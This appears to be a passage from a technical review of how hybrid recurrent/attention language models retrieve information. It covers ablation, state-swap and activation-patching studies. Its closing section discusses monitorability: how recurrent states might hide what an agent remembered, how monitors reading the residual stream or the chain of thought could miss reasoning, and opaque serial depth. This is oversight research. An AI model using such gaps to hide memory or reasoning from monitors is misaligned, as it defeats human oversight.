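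The benchmarks give little evidence about long-range memory. The slides describe the gains as next-token accuracy rather than task completion. The long-context tests used inputs of only 100 to 1,000 tokens, and the unmodified Mamba-130M already scored 100% on LongBench v2 with inputs cut to 256 tokens. Sunku Mohan and colleagues also trained a new model, Stable-Mamba, to avoid the bottleneck, and it did better on these tests. But it combined seven changes, including several timescales and a form of sparse attention, and they did not test them separately. The improvement could come from the added mechanisms even if layer 20 was never a bottleneck.

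## Which layers retrieve in hybrid models

Researchers have tested whether hybrid models retrieve facts through their recurrent states or their KV caches by switching off one kind of layer, discarding one kind of memory, or combining the memories of two different texts. Michalak and Abreu make the strongest claim from such experiments, "complete functional segregation", meaning that the attention layers do all the retrieval.

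### Switching attention off

Michalak and Abreu studied RecurrentGemma-2B and 9B, which have about two recurrent layers for each attention layer, and Jamba-Mini-1.6, which has seven. They hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco in a collection of essays and asked the models to find it. They used 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, with the sentence at ten depths. Answers that contained only parts of the sentence received partial credit.

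They then set the output of every attention head to zero while the model wrote its answer. Retrieval dropped to 0% in all three models. Attention had worked normally while the models read the prompt, so the recurrent states at the end of the prompt were the same as in the intact models. The recurrent layers alone couldn't produce the answer from whatever these states contained about the sentence.

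Repeating the text and the question restored no retrieval in the hybrid models tested when attention was off or when only one or two heads per layer were left on. Repetition can improve retrieval in purely recurrent models, because the model has already processed the question when it processes the text a second time.

A score of 0% could also mean that the model was too damaged to answer any question. With attention off during both reading and answering, RecurrentGemma-2B responded to the question about San Francisco by repeating "I am a programmer." A narrower test on the same model avoids most of this problem. Michalak and Abreu left all the heads on and blocked only attention to the hidden sentence during the answer. The score fell from 50.3% to 3.7%. The intact model does poorly because its attention reaches back only 2,048 tokens, half the length of the longest prompts. When the model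 could attend only to the hidden sentence, the score rose to 85.7%. So the 2B model needs attention to that sentence, and attention to other tokens partly interferes.

### How many heads retrieval needs

To see how much attention is enough, Michalak and Abreu kept only the k heads per layer with the most concentrated attention. They measured concentration by entropy:

H = −Σ aₜ log₂ aₜ

where aₜ is the head's attention weight on token t. A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads it evenly over 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 10.

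They report near-perfect retrieval with about 15% of the heads. This figure comes from Jamba, with 5 of 32 heads per attention layer, but their account is inconsistent. They describe Jamba's accuracy as falling sharply to zero at six heads in one passage and at four in another. RecurrentGemma-9B's accuracy declined gradually between 16 heads and 3, and the model failed at 2. The method also selects heads again as the model runs, so even a perfect score with 15% of them would not mean that the other 85% are dispensable.

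Other work also finds retrieval concentrated in few heads. In ordinary transformers, *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that only 3% to 6% of heads copy at least a tenth of the tokens that the model has to retrieve. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this concentration to convert a small Qwen3 transformer into a hybrid, keeping full attention only for the heads that mattered most for retrieval. With seven linear-attention heads for each full-attention head, their model matched the long-context performance of a hybrid with three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer.

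Attention can be sparse across tokens as well. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 lost little or no quality when its attention layers used only about one token in fifty while generating text.

### Retrieval and other abilities

If attention only retrieves, removing it should do little harm to tasks that need no retrieval. Michalak and Abreu tested this on Jamba with GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, and with MMLU:

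| Attention heads kept per layer | Points lost on GLUE | Points lost on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 32 | 9.1 | about 6 |
| None | 6.6 | about 42 |

(The paper's abstract says that the sparse model kept 84% of its MMLU performance. This can't be right, because six points would be 16% of the score only if the intact model had scored 37.5, less than the 42 points it lost without attention.)

The large loss on MMLU fits the argument by Bick and colleagues that this test requires the model to look up an answer's letter in the prompt. But the comparison with GLUE is uneven, because the MMLU prompts included five worked examples and the GLUE prompts none, which gave the model much more text to use on MMLU. Most GLUE tasks also have only two possible answers, so guessing earns about half the points, and a loss of 6.6 may be a substantial part of what the model could lose.

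Oddly, removing all the heads did less harm on GLUE than removing 85% of them. Michalak and Abreu suggest that a partly disabled attention layer can pass on misleading information. If so, some of the damage in such experiments comes from that information rather than from losing what the removed heads do.

### Keeping one memory and discarding the other

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) intervened on the model's stored memories instead of its layers. In their first method, split-prefill, the model reads a context normally. The researchers then keep either its KV cache or its recurrent state and clear the other, and the model processes a question with all its layers active. The recurrent state includes the short convolution's stored inputs.

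They used small tasks, each testing one ability. In one, the context is a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries and the question asks for one value. In another, the context is an instruction such as "Answer only in French" and the question is in English. In a third, the context describes a persona, such as a pirate, and another language model judges whether the answer fits the persona. The table gives the scores in percent for six of their nine models. The intact models scored 99 or 100 on the dictionary task, 94 to 99 on language and 69 to 99 on persona.

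| Model | Dictionary: KV cache only | Dictionary: state only | Language: KV cache only | Language: state only | Persona: KV cache only | Persona: state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 14 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99 | 0 | 8 | 83 | 31 | 66 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 94 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 14 | 80 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 99 | 0 | 1 | 72 | 8 | 94 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 64 | 0 | 1 | 79 | 6 | 28 |
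| Falcon-H1-34B | 85 | 0 | 25 | 41 | 33 | 18 |

Exact values come from the KV cache in every model, and the language of the answer comes mostly from the recurrent state. Persona also comes mostly from the state, except in the 34B and 7B versions of Falcon-H1, where it depends slightly more on the KV cache. Afendulev and colleagues also attribute the tone of an answer to the state, but they did not measure tone.

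State size can't explain the zeros, because retrieval also failed with very short dictionaries and with lists of 4 to 10 items. But a software error could have caused them. Many public implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state if the next input is longer than one token, so the "state only" condition ends up testing a model with no context. Afendulev and colleagues therefore checked that restoring the state changed each model's output. In one model it changed nothing until they fed in the question one token at a time. Similar experiments need the same check.

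A follow-up question tested separately whether Qwen3.5-9B knew which language was requested and whether it used that language. With only the KV cache, the model named the language in English 90% of the time, but named it in the requested language only 5% of the time. With only the state, it named the language in English 10% of the time and in the requested language 95% of the time. The KV cache evidently contained the instruction, but the model didn't act on it. The state can also supply a specific piece of information, since the model had to identify one of 20 languages.

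### Crossing the memories of two texts

Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that clearing a memory puts the model in an unusual situation, because the two memories normally develop together. Their second method, state-swap, therefore leaves neither memory empty. The model reads two contexts, each with its own dictionary and language instruction. The researchers combine the KV cache from the first with the recurrent state from the second, then ask the model for a dictionary value.

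Suppose a model has the KV cache from a context that pairs a key with "apple" and asks for French, and the recurrent state from a context that pairs the same key with "stone" and asks for German. The model usually gives the value "apple" in a German answer. Qwen3.5-4B and 9B did this in every trial, and Falcon-H1-3B did it in 99%. The rate was lower in Falcon-H1-7B (87% to 89%) and Falcon-H1-34B (about 72%), always because the language didn't follow the state. The values almost always followed the KV cache.

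This is better evidence than the cleared caches, but it shows only which source the model uses when the two conflict. The state from the second context may still have contained information about "stone" that the model didn't use because the KV cache held a clearer answer.

The same division matters to services that store processed passages and combine them for new questions. *LinearKV* (2026) reports that merging the recurrent states of all the passages was unnecessary in two hybrids with Gated DeltaNet layers and harmful in one with Mamba-2 layers. This is expected if the facts needed for the answers come from the KV caches. But the states also combine poorly because the model computed each one without seeing the other passages, so the result doesn't show that the states contain no facts.

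### What the state keeps of a word list

Afendulev and colleagues also tested what the state retains, if not exact values. They gave the models lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and asked whether "sleep" was in the list. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes 87% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated words. With only its KV cache, it made neither mistake. The state seems to preserve the topic of a list much better than the individual words.

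In a similar test, the list contained "sunflower" and "moonlight" and the question was about "sunlight". With only the state available, Qwen3.5-4B accepted such recombined words 32% of the time and words with just one matching part 5% to 18% of the time. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state keeps the parts of words but loses which parts belong together. The loss isn't complete, since the model accepted words that were in the list 53% of the time. If the state held only separate parts, the model should have accepted listed and recombined words about equally often.

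### Predicting ordinary text

Recurrent layers matter more for predicting ordinary text. Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, removed each kind of layer from Qwen3.5 and measured how much less likely the correct text became. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, did the same with two models below a billion parameters. The table shows the factor by which perplexity rose. The first study's figures are converted from changes in log-likelihood, assuming natural logarithms.

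| Study, model and text | Without attention | Without recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, Singh and colleagues, Qwen3.5, retrieval questions | 200 | 4.5 |
| Lee, Singh and colleagues, Qwen3.5, books | 3.7 | 40 |
| Borobia and colleagues, Falcon-H1-0.5B, Wikipedia | 3.2 | 53 |
| Borobia and colleagues, Qwen3.5-0.8B, Wikipedia | 82 | 35,200 |

The last row exaggerates the difference. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 recurrent layers and only 6 attention layers, and Borobia and colleagues skipped whole layers, including their feed-forward parts. As a control, they removed six layers at random, which raised perplexity to 41,154 on average, compared with 625 for the six attention layers. They take this as a sign that the model can spare its attention layers more easily than others. But the average is so high because of one trial that removed the first layer. The other trials averaged 350, so removing six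 random layers usually did less harm than removing the attention layers.

The position of a layer can matter more than its type. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small hybrids in which Mamba and attention layers alternate. Removing the layers of whichever type came first in each block hurt performance most, on both commonsense and recall tests. This mainly shows an effect of layer order, though Lee, Singh and colleagues cite the study as evidence that recurrence contributes more to likelihood.

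Falcon-H1's parallel design avoids both problems, because Borobia and colleagues could zero either the Mamba-2 or the attention path in a block while keeping the feed-forward part. Perplexity still rose far more without Mamba-2, but removing either path lowered the MMLU score to about 23%, slightly below guessing. A model can therefore fail completely on a task that depends on a few prompt tokens even when its perplexity changes little.

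### Does complete segregation follow?

These experiments give good reason to believe that exact retrieval in current hybrids needs attention. The evidence comes from zeroing heads, which also disabled retrieval in Zamba2, from crossing caches, and from exchanging weights in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In that study, fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning damaged long-range recall in hybrids converted from transformers, in one case lowering the needle score at 256,000 tokens from 67.2% to 9.4%. Restoring only the attention layers' earlier query and key matrices repaired much of the damage without further training.

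Removing attention can't show that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. To show that, Michalak and Abreu would have had to remove the recurrent layers and find retrieval intact, which they didn't try. When Afendulev and colleagues cleared the recurrent state, dictionary accuracy in Falcon-H1-3B fell from 100% to 64%, so the state may help with retrieval even though it can't do the task alone.

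Keeping only the KV cache doesn't isolate attention either. An attention layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream, which already includes the outputs of the recurrent layers below it, so the cache contains some of what those layers computed. *Who Asks, Who Answers* reports that recurrent layers also help compute the query.

A score of zero after removal is also weak evidence about what a recurrent layer can do, because removal gives the layer such unfamiliar inputs that it might hold the answer but be unable to use it. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, avoid this problem by substituting activations from matched prompts. They found that in some hybrids, recurrent layers above the last attention layer perform retrieval.

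Training also matters, because a model trained without attention from the start learns to retrieve a little through its state. When Bick and colleagues converted a Qwen2 transformer with 1.5 billion parameters into a recurrent model with no attention heads, it still scored 16.0% on the dictionary task and 32.1% on extracting facts from web pages. Ten attention heads raised the scores to 100% and 81.0%.

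Lee, Singh and colleagues showed that an already trained hybrid can learn this too. They blocked either attention or the recurrent state from carrying information between a document and a question, while all layers kept working within each part. Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of the questions with both routes open, 20.2% with only attention and 5.1% with only the recurrent state. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the first two figures to 34.6% and 25.0%, but the figure for the recurrent state alone barely changed, at 5.0%.

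They then added a second training objective, in which the model had to answer while attention to the document was blocked. Accuracy rose to 22.8% through the state alone, nearly as high as through attention alone (23.7%), and to 38.5% with both routes open. Only about a third of the test questions have answers that appear word for word in the document, so the improvement may come more from summarising than from exact recall. Even so, the low score before this training must have come from the model learning to rely on attention when it was available, rather than from a fixed limit of the recurrent layers.

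## How recurrent and attention layers cooperate in a hybrid lookup

Removing attention from a hybrid model destroys exact retrieval, but this doesn't show which layers determine what the attention heads look for. Two studies from late 2026 traced the whole path from question to answer. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen traced it for lookups in a small dictionary, and Kale and colleagues traced it for questions that take two lookups, where the second depends on the result of the first.

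### Two blocks and a reader

Zeng and colleagues tested two sizes each of Qwen3.5, whose recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. Each prompt contained eight pairs such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", then the question "What is the value of mango?" and the start of an answer, "The value of mango is". All four models got at least 99% of these prompts right.

Qwen3.5-9B has eight blocks, each with three recurrent layers followed by an attention layer. Zeng and colleagues cut layers from the end of the model, as Bick and colleagues had done with other models. Retrieval rose above chance only when the remaining layers included attention layer 19 (counting from 0), which Zeng and colleagues call the reader.

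They then tested each recurrent block in two ways. To remove a block, they set the outputs of its recurrent layers to zero at every token and left the feed-forward parts in place. To transplant a block's output, a form of activation patching, they ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the output at the final token from one run into the other. If that output determines what the model looks up, the model should answer the question from the prompt the output came from. The table gives the results, in percent, for the two blocks that matter.

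| Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention on the right entry after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 100 | 83 | – |
| First block (layers 0 to 2) | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Block before the reader (layers 16 to 18) | 100 | 6 | 99 |

Zeng and colleagues call the first block Encode and the block before the reader Address. In their account, Encode puts each token's identity into a form that later layers can use, and Address builds a representation of the requested key at the final token. The reader computes its query from this representation and fetches the value from the dictionary.

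The lookup doesn't need the Encode block to move information between tokens. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the whole block in Qwen3.5-9B with a linear map that treats each token separately, accuracy stayed at 100%. Removing just the block's first layer lowered accuracy to 5% or less in every model, but removal can damage more than retrieval. Zeroing the block's recurrent layers raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.6 to 1,059, which means the model could hardly process text at all. Layer 0 of Mamba-370M had a similar role in the indirect-object task.

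### How the Address block sets the query

The Address block helps the reader mainly by shaping its query, rather than the dictionary keys that the query has to match. Zeng and colleagues tested this by recomputing the reader's attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the block, and the other from a normal run. When they replaced the query, the right entry received the most attention on only about half of the prompts. When they replaced the keys instead, it did so on every prompt.

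The information about the requested key comes from the Address block's recurrent state. Zeng and colleagues copied the states of the three Address layers from one prompt into another just before the final token, then let the model process that token. This redirected 99% of the answers. Replacing the block's input at the final token had no effect, and neither did copying the states of the first block or of the block before Address.

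However, the state doesn't have to hold the key for long in this experiment. The prompt ends with "The value of mango is" and a formatting mark, so "mango" is only a couple of tokens before the model's answer, within reach of a four-token convolution. Leaving out the repeated key would be a stricter test of whether the state can hold a question over a longer distance.

Transformers divide the work in a similar way, forming the query first and reading afterwards. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, copied the middle-layer residual stream at the last token from one prompt to another, and the models answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, moved only the query vectors of a few attention heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. When they took the queries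 from a prompt that asked for a fruit, the model picked the fruit from a second prompt's list, even though the second prompt asked for something else. Transfers of this kind worked in 86% of cases. The new finding in hybrids is that recurrent layers can form the query.

### Why removal missed the Address block

The Address block in Qwen3.5-9B determines the answer in 99% of transplants, yet the model answers perfectly without it, because other blocks carry the same information more weakly. Suppose the Address block supports "mango" with a strength of 3 and the later recurrent blocks support it with a strength of 1. Removing the Address block still leaves "mango" ahead by 1 to 0, while transplanting an Address output for "cherry" puts "cherry" ahead by 3 to 1.

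The measurements fit this picture. Zeng and colleagues report that the recurrent blocks after Address also carry a weak signal of the requested key, and that attention layers 23 and 27 recover the answer when the reader at layer 19 fails. The damage reduced the right value's logit lead over an alternative from 23.8 to 11.6, but the block would have seemed irrelevant if only accuracy had been recorded.

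Ablation is known to have this problem in transformers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer is removed, another has a larger effect and partly makes up for the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that in the indirect-object circuit, the compensating components already counteract the removed ones in the intact model. The weak signal in Qwen3.5 is likewise present before ablation.

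Transplants show that a block's output can override the rest of the model, but not that the model depends on it. There is separate evidence of dependence for the smaller models, where removing the Address block lowered accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to 0% in Granite 4.0-1B.

### Exchanging blocks between Qwen and Granite

Zeng and colleagues next tested whether one model family could use the other's Address block. The two families represent the same text with different vectors, so the researchers fitted linear maps to translate between them, without changing either model's weights. They first transplanted only the block's output at the final token, then replaced the receiver's whole block with the donor's. The table gives the results in percent.

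| Donor and receiver | Redirected by donor's output | Accuracy with no block | With donor's block | With donor's block, recurrent layers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B into Granite 4.0-1B | 98 | 1 | 92 | 28 |
| Granite 4.0-1B into Qwen3.5-0.8B | 91 | 30 | 95 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B into Granite 4.0-7B | 99 | 0 | 94 | 18 |
| Granite 4.0-7B into Qwen3.5-9B | 83 | 35 | 46 | 21 |

The last row, Granite 4.0-7B, is the exception. It spreads the work over two Address blocks with an attention layer between them, and the researchers had to omit that layer when they inserted the blocks into Qwen. They also measured Qwen's accuracy right after layer 19 so that later layers couldn't compensate, and there even the intact model scored only 75%.

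The zeroed versions show that the donor's recurrent layers, rather than the translation or the feed-forward parts, produce the effect. Replacing the block with a simple linear map did no better, at 30% or less. But the controls don't include a different recurrent block from the donor model. In these prompts, the Address block has to bring a recent word to the final token in a form the reader can use, and many recurrent blocks might be able to do that after translation. The exchange is therefore good evidence that the two families represent the requested key in compatible ways, but weaker evidence that both have learned the same special-purpose computation.

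### Several Address blocks in larger models

The circuit changes with size. The table shows six Qwen3.5 models, with the accuracy that remained after Zeng and colleagues removed all the Address blocks and the share of answers they could redirect by transplanting them together. (The figures appear to be averages over three prompt formats, which is why the value for the 9B model is slightly below 100%.)

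| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 34% | 75% |

In models up to 9B, one Address block guides three readers because the first reader passes the query on to the later ones. In the two largest models, the first reader no longer does this, and different Address blocks guide different readers, so no single block can redirect the answer. Transplanting one block at a time in the 27B model would therefore have revealed nothing, just as removing blocks reveals nothing there.

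It is less clear whether size causes the change. The 35B model is a mixture of experts that uses only 3 billion parameters per token, and it depends on its Address blocks far more than the 9B model does. That leaves one dense model above 9B, which also has twice as many layers as the 9B model, so depth may matter more than the number of parameters.

### The ball, Alice and the garden

In the dictionary task, the question names the key. Kale and colleagues studied questions in which the model has to work out the key first. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model has to answer "Where is the ball?" by finding Alice and then using her name to find the garden.

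At some layer, the residual stream at the final token must contain something that leads to the answer. It could be the computed key (Alice), a pointer to the line of the prompt with the relevant fact, or the finished answer. Kale and colleagues told these apart by moving the final token's residual vector from one story into another. In the first story, the ball belongs to Alice, and line 14 places her in the office. The second story asks about a pen, which is in the bedroom. It places Alice in the garden, Bob in the kitchen and Carol in the hall, and Bob's place is on line 14. Each possibility then predicts a different place:

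| What the moved vector contains | Place that becomes more likely |
|---|---|
| The computed key, Alice | Garden |
| A pointer to line 14 | Kitchen |
| The finished answer | Office |
| None of these | Hall, no more than the others |

The hall serves as a baseline, so if the logit of "garden" rises by 1.5 and that of "hall" by 0.4, the key's effect is 1.1. The researchers repeated the transplant at every layer, using 200 generated stories per test, each with 17 facts. Most prompts used either arbitrary codes and numbers or names and apartment numbers instead of the places in this example. The twelve models included hybrids and ordinary transformers.

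In Nemotron-H-8B, just before its last attention layer, the key had an effect of 1.13 and the line pointer had an effect of 0.36. The vector therefore contained both, but mostly the key. In the transformer Qwen2.5-7B, the two effects were equal at the corresponding point. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) had already found that transformers combine position with other cues, and that position becomes unreliable for entries in the middle of a long list.

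The effects are not always strong enough to decide the answer. When the key and the line pointer led to different places, Nemotron-H ranked the key's place first among seven candidates in 39% of cases, compared with the 14% expected by chance.

### From key to answer

In Nemotron-H, which has 4 attention layers among its 52, a probe could first decode the key at layer 29, an attention layer. The key's causal effect grew until layer 40, the last attention layer. The key's effect fell sharply across that layer, while the effect of the finished answer rose sharply. Attention layers accounted for 95% of the total rise in the answer's effect, or 86% when the answers were places instead of numbers.

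In all twelve models, Kale and colleagues found that the key had its largest effect just before the layer that did most to turn it into an answer. They describe this layer as consuming the key, but probes could still read the key afterwards. The model can no longer do much with the key after this layer, especially where no attention layers remain.

Between the attention layers, recurrent layers help keep the key available. In Nemotron-H, replacing the final-token outputs of three recurrent layers with outputs from a run in which the key was Bob cut the model's lookup of Alice to 10% of its normal strength. Replacing three comparison layers left it at 72%. The lookup of Bob rose to only 31% with the first set of layers and 26% with the comparison set. The chosen layers are clearly needed for finding Alice, but the evidence that they alone carry the key's identity is weak. The result was clearer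 in Granite 4.0 Micro, where most of the effect came from a single recurrent layer, layer 24.

The reading depends on a few heads. In Nemotron-H's layer 40, copying the changes in 8 of the 32 heads reproduced nearly all of the transplant's effect, and no random set of eight did as well. In Granite, the best eight heads accounted for about 70% to 75% of the effect. The heads also actually look up information in the new story, since replacing their outputs with those from the first story removed most of the key's effect.

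Transformers can solve such questions with a similar sequence. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer in which one attention layer fetched the intermediate item to the final token and the next used it to fetch the answer. This method needs an additional attention layer for every step. If hybrids work the same way, a model with only four attention layers could have too few for longer chains, though neither study tested questions with more than two steps.

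### Retrieval after the last attention layer

Several recurrent layers follow the last attention layer in these hybrids. Kale and colleagues tested whether those layers can look something up in their recurrent states. They ran the model normally on the question about the ball up to the final token, then replaced the late layers' states with states from another prompt. One version of that prompt placed Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and the other swapped their locations. Both versions contained a question about Carol's cup, so the answer to both was "hall". If the late layers look up Alice's location in their states, the swap should make "kitchen" more likely relative to both "garden" and "hall".

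It did so in four of seven hybrids. The second column gives the factor by which the exchange multiplied the odds of "kitchen" over "garden". For the third column, the researchers removed the last attention layer's output at the final token and counted how much more often "kitchen" became the model's first choice.

| Model | Odds multiplied by | Extra first choices without the attention update, percentage points |
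|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 2.7 | 22 |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 1.7 | 11 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, Nemotron-H-47B, RecurrentGemma-9B | no effect | – |

With attention working normally, the exchange changed the odds between the answers but not their ranking. If "garden" is 55 times as likely as "kitchen", a factor of 2.7 still leaves it about 20 times as likely.

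A real lookup best explains the control results. In Nemotron-H, swapping two places irrelevant to the question changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. When the researchers also moved the facts to different lines, the answer depended on Alice rather than on her original line. The late layers must therefore match the key against the contents of their states, as in an associative memory. The question never mentions Alice, so the model has to compute that key itself.

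It is unknown why only some hybrids do this. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 is a pruned and distilled version of the 12B model, which shows no such effect. RecurrentGemma is easier to explain because its state is a simple vector with no keys to match. The type of answer also matters. In Nemotron-H, the effect disappeared when room numbers replaced the places, although the model solved that version more reliably.

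Removing the late layers would not have revealed this lookup either. Replacing their outputs with averages lowered Nemotron-H's accuracy by only 2.5 points, because attention had usually determined the answer by then. Afendulev and colleagues found no exact retrieval when a hybrid kept only its recurrent state, but their result is compatible with a weak lookup. They counted correct answers, so a lookup that shifted the answer probabilities without changing the model's top choice would have scored zero.

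### Where the accounts meet and where they stop

The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, but both found that recurrent layers prepare what attention then looks up. They may have found the same step in Granite. Zeng and colleagues located most of the Address effect in Granite 4.0-1B in layer 23, shortly before an attention layer at 25. Kale and colleagues found that the most important recurrent layer in Granite 4.0 Micro was layer 24, which also comes just before an attention layer. Layer 24 might supply the query for the first lookup, which finds Alice, rather than carry her name to the second. Kale and colleagues say that their swap can't show which layers prepared the key. Repeating the swap with the attention layer at 25 held fixed would help show whether layer 24 supplies the query or carries the name.

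Both studies used short generated lists with one-word or numerical answers. Neither tested natural text, contexts of many thousands of tokens, or a model that reasons in writing before it answers. A long context could change the result because the recurrent state might have to hold the question, or a half-finished step, while the model processes much more text.

The position of the question probably matters too. In both studies it came after the facts, so the model had to search facts it had already read. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that when the question comes first, their transformer relies more on marking the matching items as it reads them, and moving the query vectors then has little effect. In a hybrid, recurrent layers could do this marking, but Yarden and colleagues' phonebook experiments suggest that Mamba-2 layers often recognise the right entry too late.

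The model may also process questions differently when they draw on facts in its weights. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) examined two-step questions of this kind in transformers and found that feed-forward layers did more than attention to promote the final answer. Attention's large share in Nemotron-H may therefore hold only for facts in the prompt.

Finally, how the layers divide the work may depend on how the model was trained. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, trained hybrids with two attention layers and two layers of Kimi Delta Attention to copy five digits across a gap of 64 or 8,192 blanks. They measured each layer's contribution by replacing its output with its output from a run with a different digit. The recurrent layers took over the copying, even across the long gap. When the researchers froze the recurrent layers during training, the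 attention layers quickly began to learn the task. If the freeze started early enough, the attention layers kept the task after the recurrent layers resumed learning. The attention layers also did more of the copying when more of the training examples had long gaps.

The task suits recurrent layers unusually well because blanks add little to the recurrent state that could interfere with the five digits. But the result means that attention layers don't automatically become the ones that retrieve. Shen and colleagues also froze the recurrent layers early in the pretraining of language models with up to a billion parameters, and these models did better on retrieval tests than models trained the usual way.

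## Does a fixed-size state make a model easier or harder to oversee?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well one can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A recurrent state could help monitorability by giving overseers a place to look for what the model remembers, but it might also hurt it by letting the model do more reasoning that never appears in its text.

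### One array of known size

A purely recurrent model such as Mamba stores information about earlier tokens only in its recurrent states and the few recent inputs kept for its short convolutions. In Mamba-2.8B, the states hold about 5.2 million numbers, as many as Pythia-2.8B's KV cache holds after 32 tokens. The convolutions also need the last three inputs of every channel, which adds 983,040 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a complete snapshot of Mamba's memory takes about 12.5 megabytes, regardless of input length. Pythia's cache takes 671 megabytes at 2,048 tokens at the same precision.

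The constant size is convenient for oversight because a researcher can train one probe on the state and apply it at any point in any text, subtract the states that two documents leave behind, or replace one state with another. Such edits can be powerful, as the state transplants in Qwen3.5-9B's dictionary lookups showed.

The advantage in size reverses for anyone who wants a record of how the memory changed. A KV cache already contains this record, because each token adds new entries and leaves the old ones alone. Each token updates the whole recurrent state, so a full record needs a new snapshot at every token. Over 2,048 tokens, the snapshots of Mamba's states would contain 10.7 billion numbers, 32 times as many as Pythia's cache. Saving the text and running the model again takes less storage, and it recovers every state because the text and the weights determine them all.

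The argument is also weaker for hybrids, which include most of the large recurrent models in use. Hybrids store exact details mostly in the KV cache, so an overseer has to inspect both the cache and the fixed-size state.

### What a snapshot leaves out

Suppose an agent reads a password, uses it, and then works on something else for an hour. A transformer's cache still has entries for the password's tokens, but in a recurrent model, later updates may have erased the password from the state. Someone who inspects only the last snapshot of that state could then miss that the agent ever had the password.

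Rerunning the model on the same text recovers its earlier states, but only if someone has kept the text. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor (2026) warns that future systems might store memories as vectors instead of readable text. A saved recurrent state would be such a memory if the developer discarded the text that produced it.

The tools for reading a state are also less developed. Hidden-attention maps cover only part of a Mamba block, ablation can point to several different sets of heads, and fewer than 1% of the features in one dictionary for recurrent states reappeared after retraining. Transformers have similar but usually less severe problems. Taylor reports that developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but considers more advanced methods for reading a model's internals too immature for broad safety-critical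 use.

A monitor that reads only the residual stream, as most transformer tools do, would miss some of the information a recurrent model stores in its state. Wang and Reid found concepts with their state lens that they did not find with their residual lens. With current tools, a recurrent model's internals are therefore probably harder to monitor than a transformer's, even though its memory is smaller and in one place. This is an argument, not an experimental result, because Wang and Reid measured how well a lens recovers known concepts, not how well a monitor detects misbehaviour.

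### Reasoning that never reaches the text

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers use other models to check it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this monitoring a promising but possibly fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

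A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. Information moves up through the layers, and a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as text. On a task that needs a long sequence of steps, the model therefore has to do some of its reasoning in the chain of thought, where a monitor can read it.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made this argument quantitative. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through this circuit that doesn't pass through something interpretable, such as a written token. If several circuits compute the same function, the measure uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. For example, adding eight numbers one at a time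 takes seven steps, but the depth is three because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so the depths calculated in practice are upper bounds. For the transformer Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,662 at the maximum text length, and only 340 of that depends on text length.

### Why a linear recurrence adds little

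Recurrence seems to undermine the argument, because a recurrent state carries information from one token to the next without it being written out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures for this reason. Their calculation for recurrent networks adds at least one step per token, but this need not apply to Mamba, because its linear updates can be merged.

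Suppose one token changes a state number h to 0.5h + 3 and the next changes the result to 0.9 times itself plus 1. Together they give

0.9(0.5h + 3) + 1 = 0.45h + 3.7

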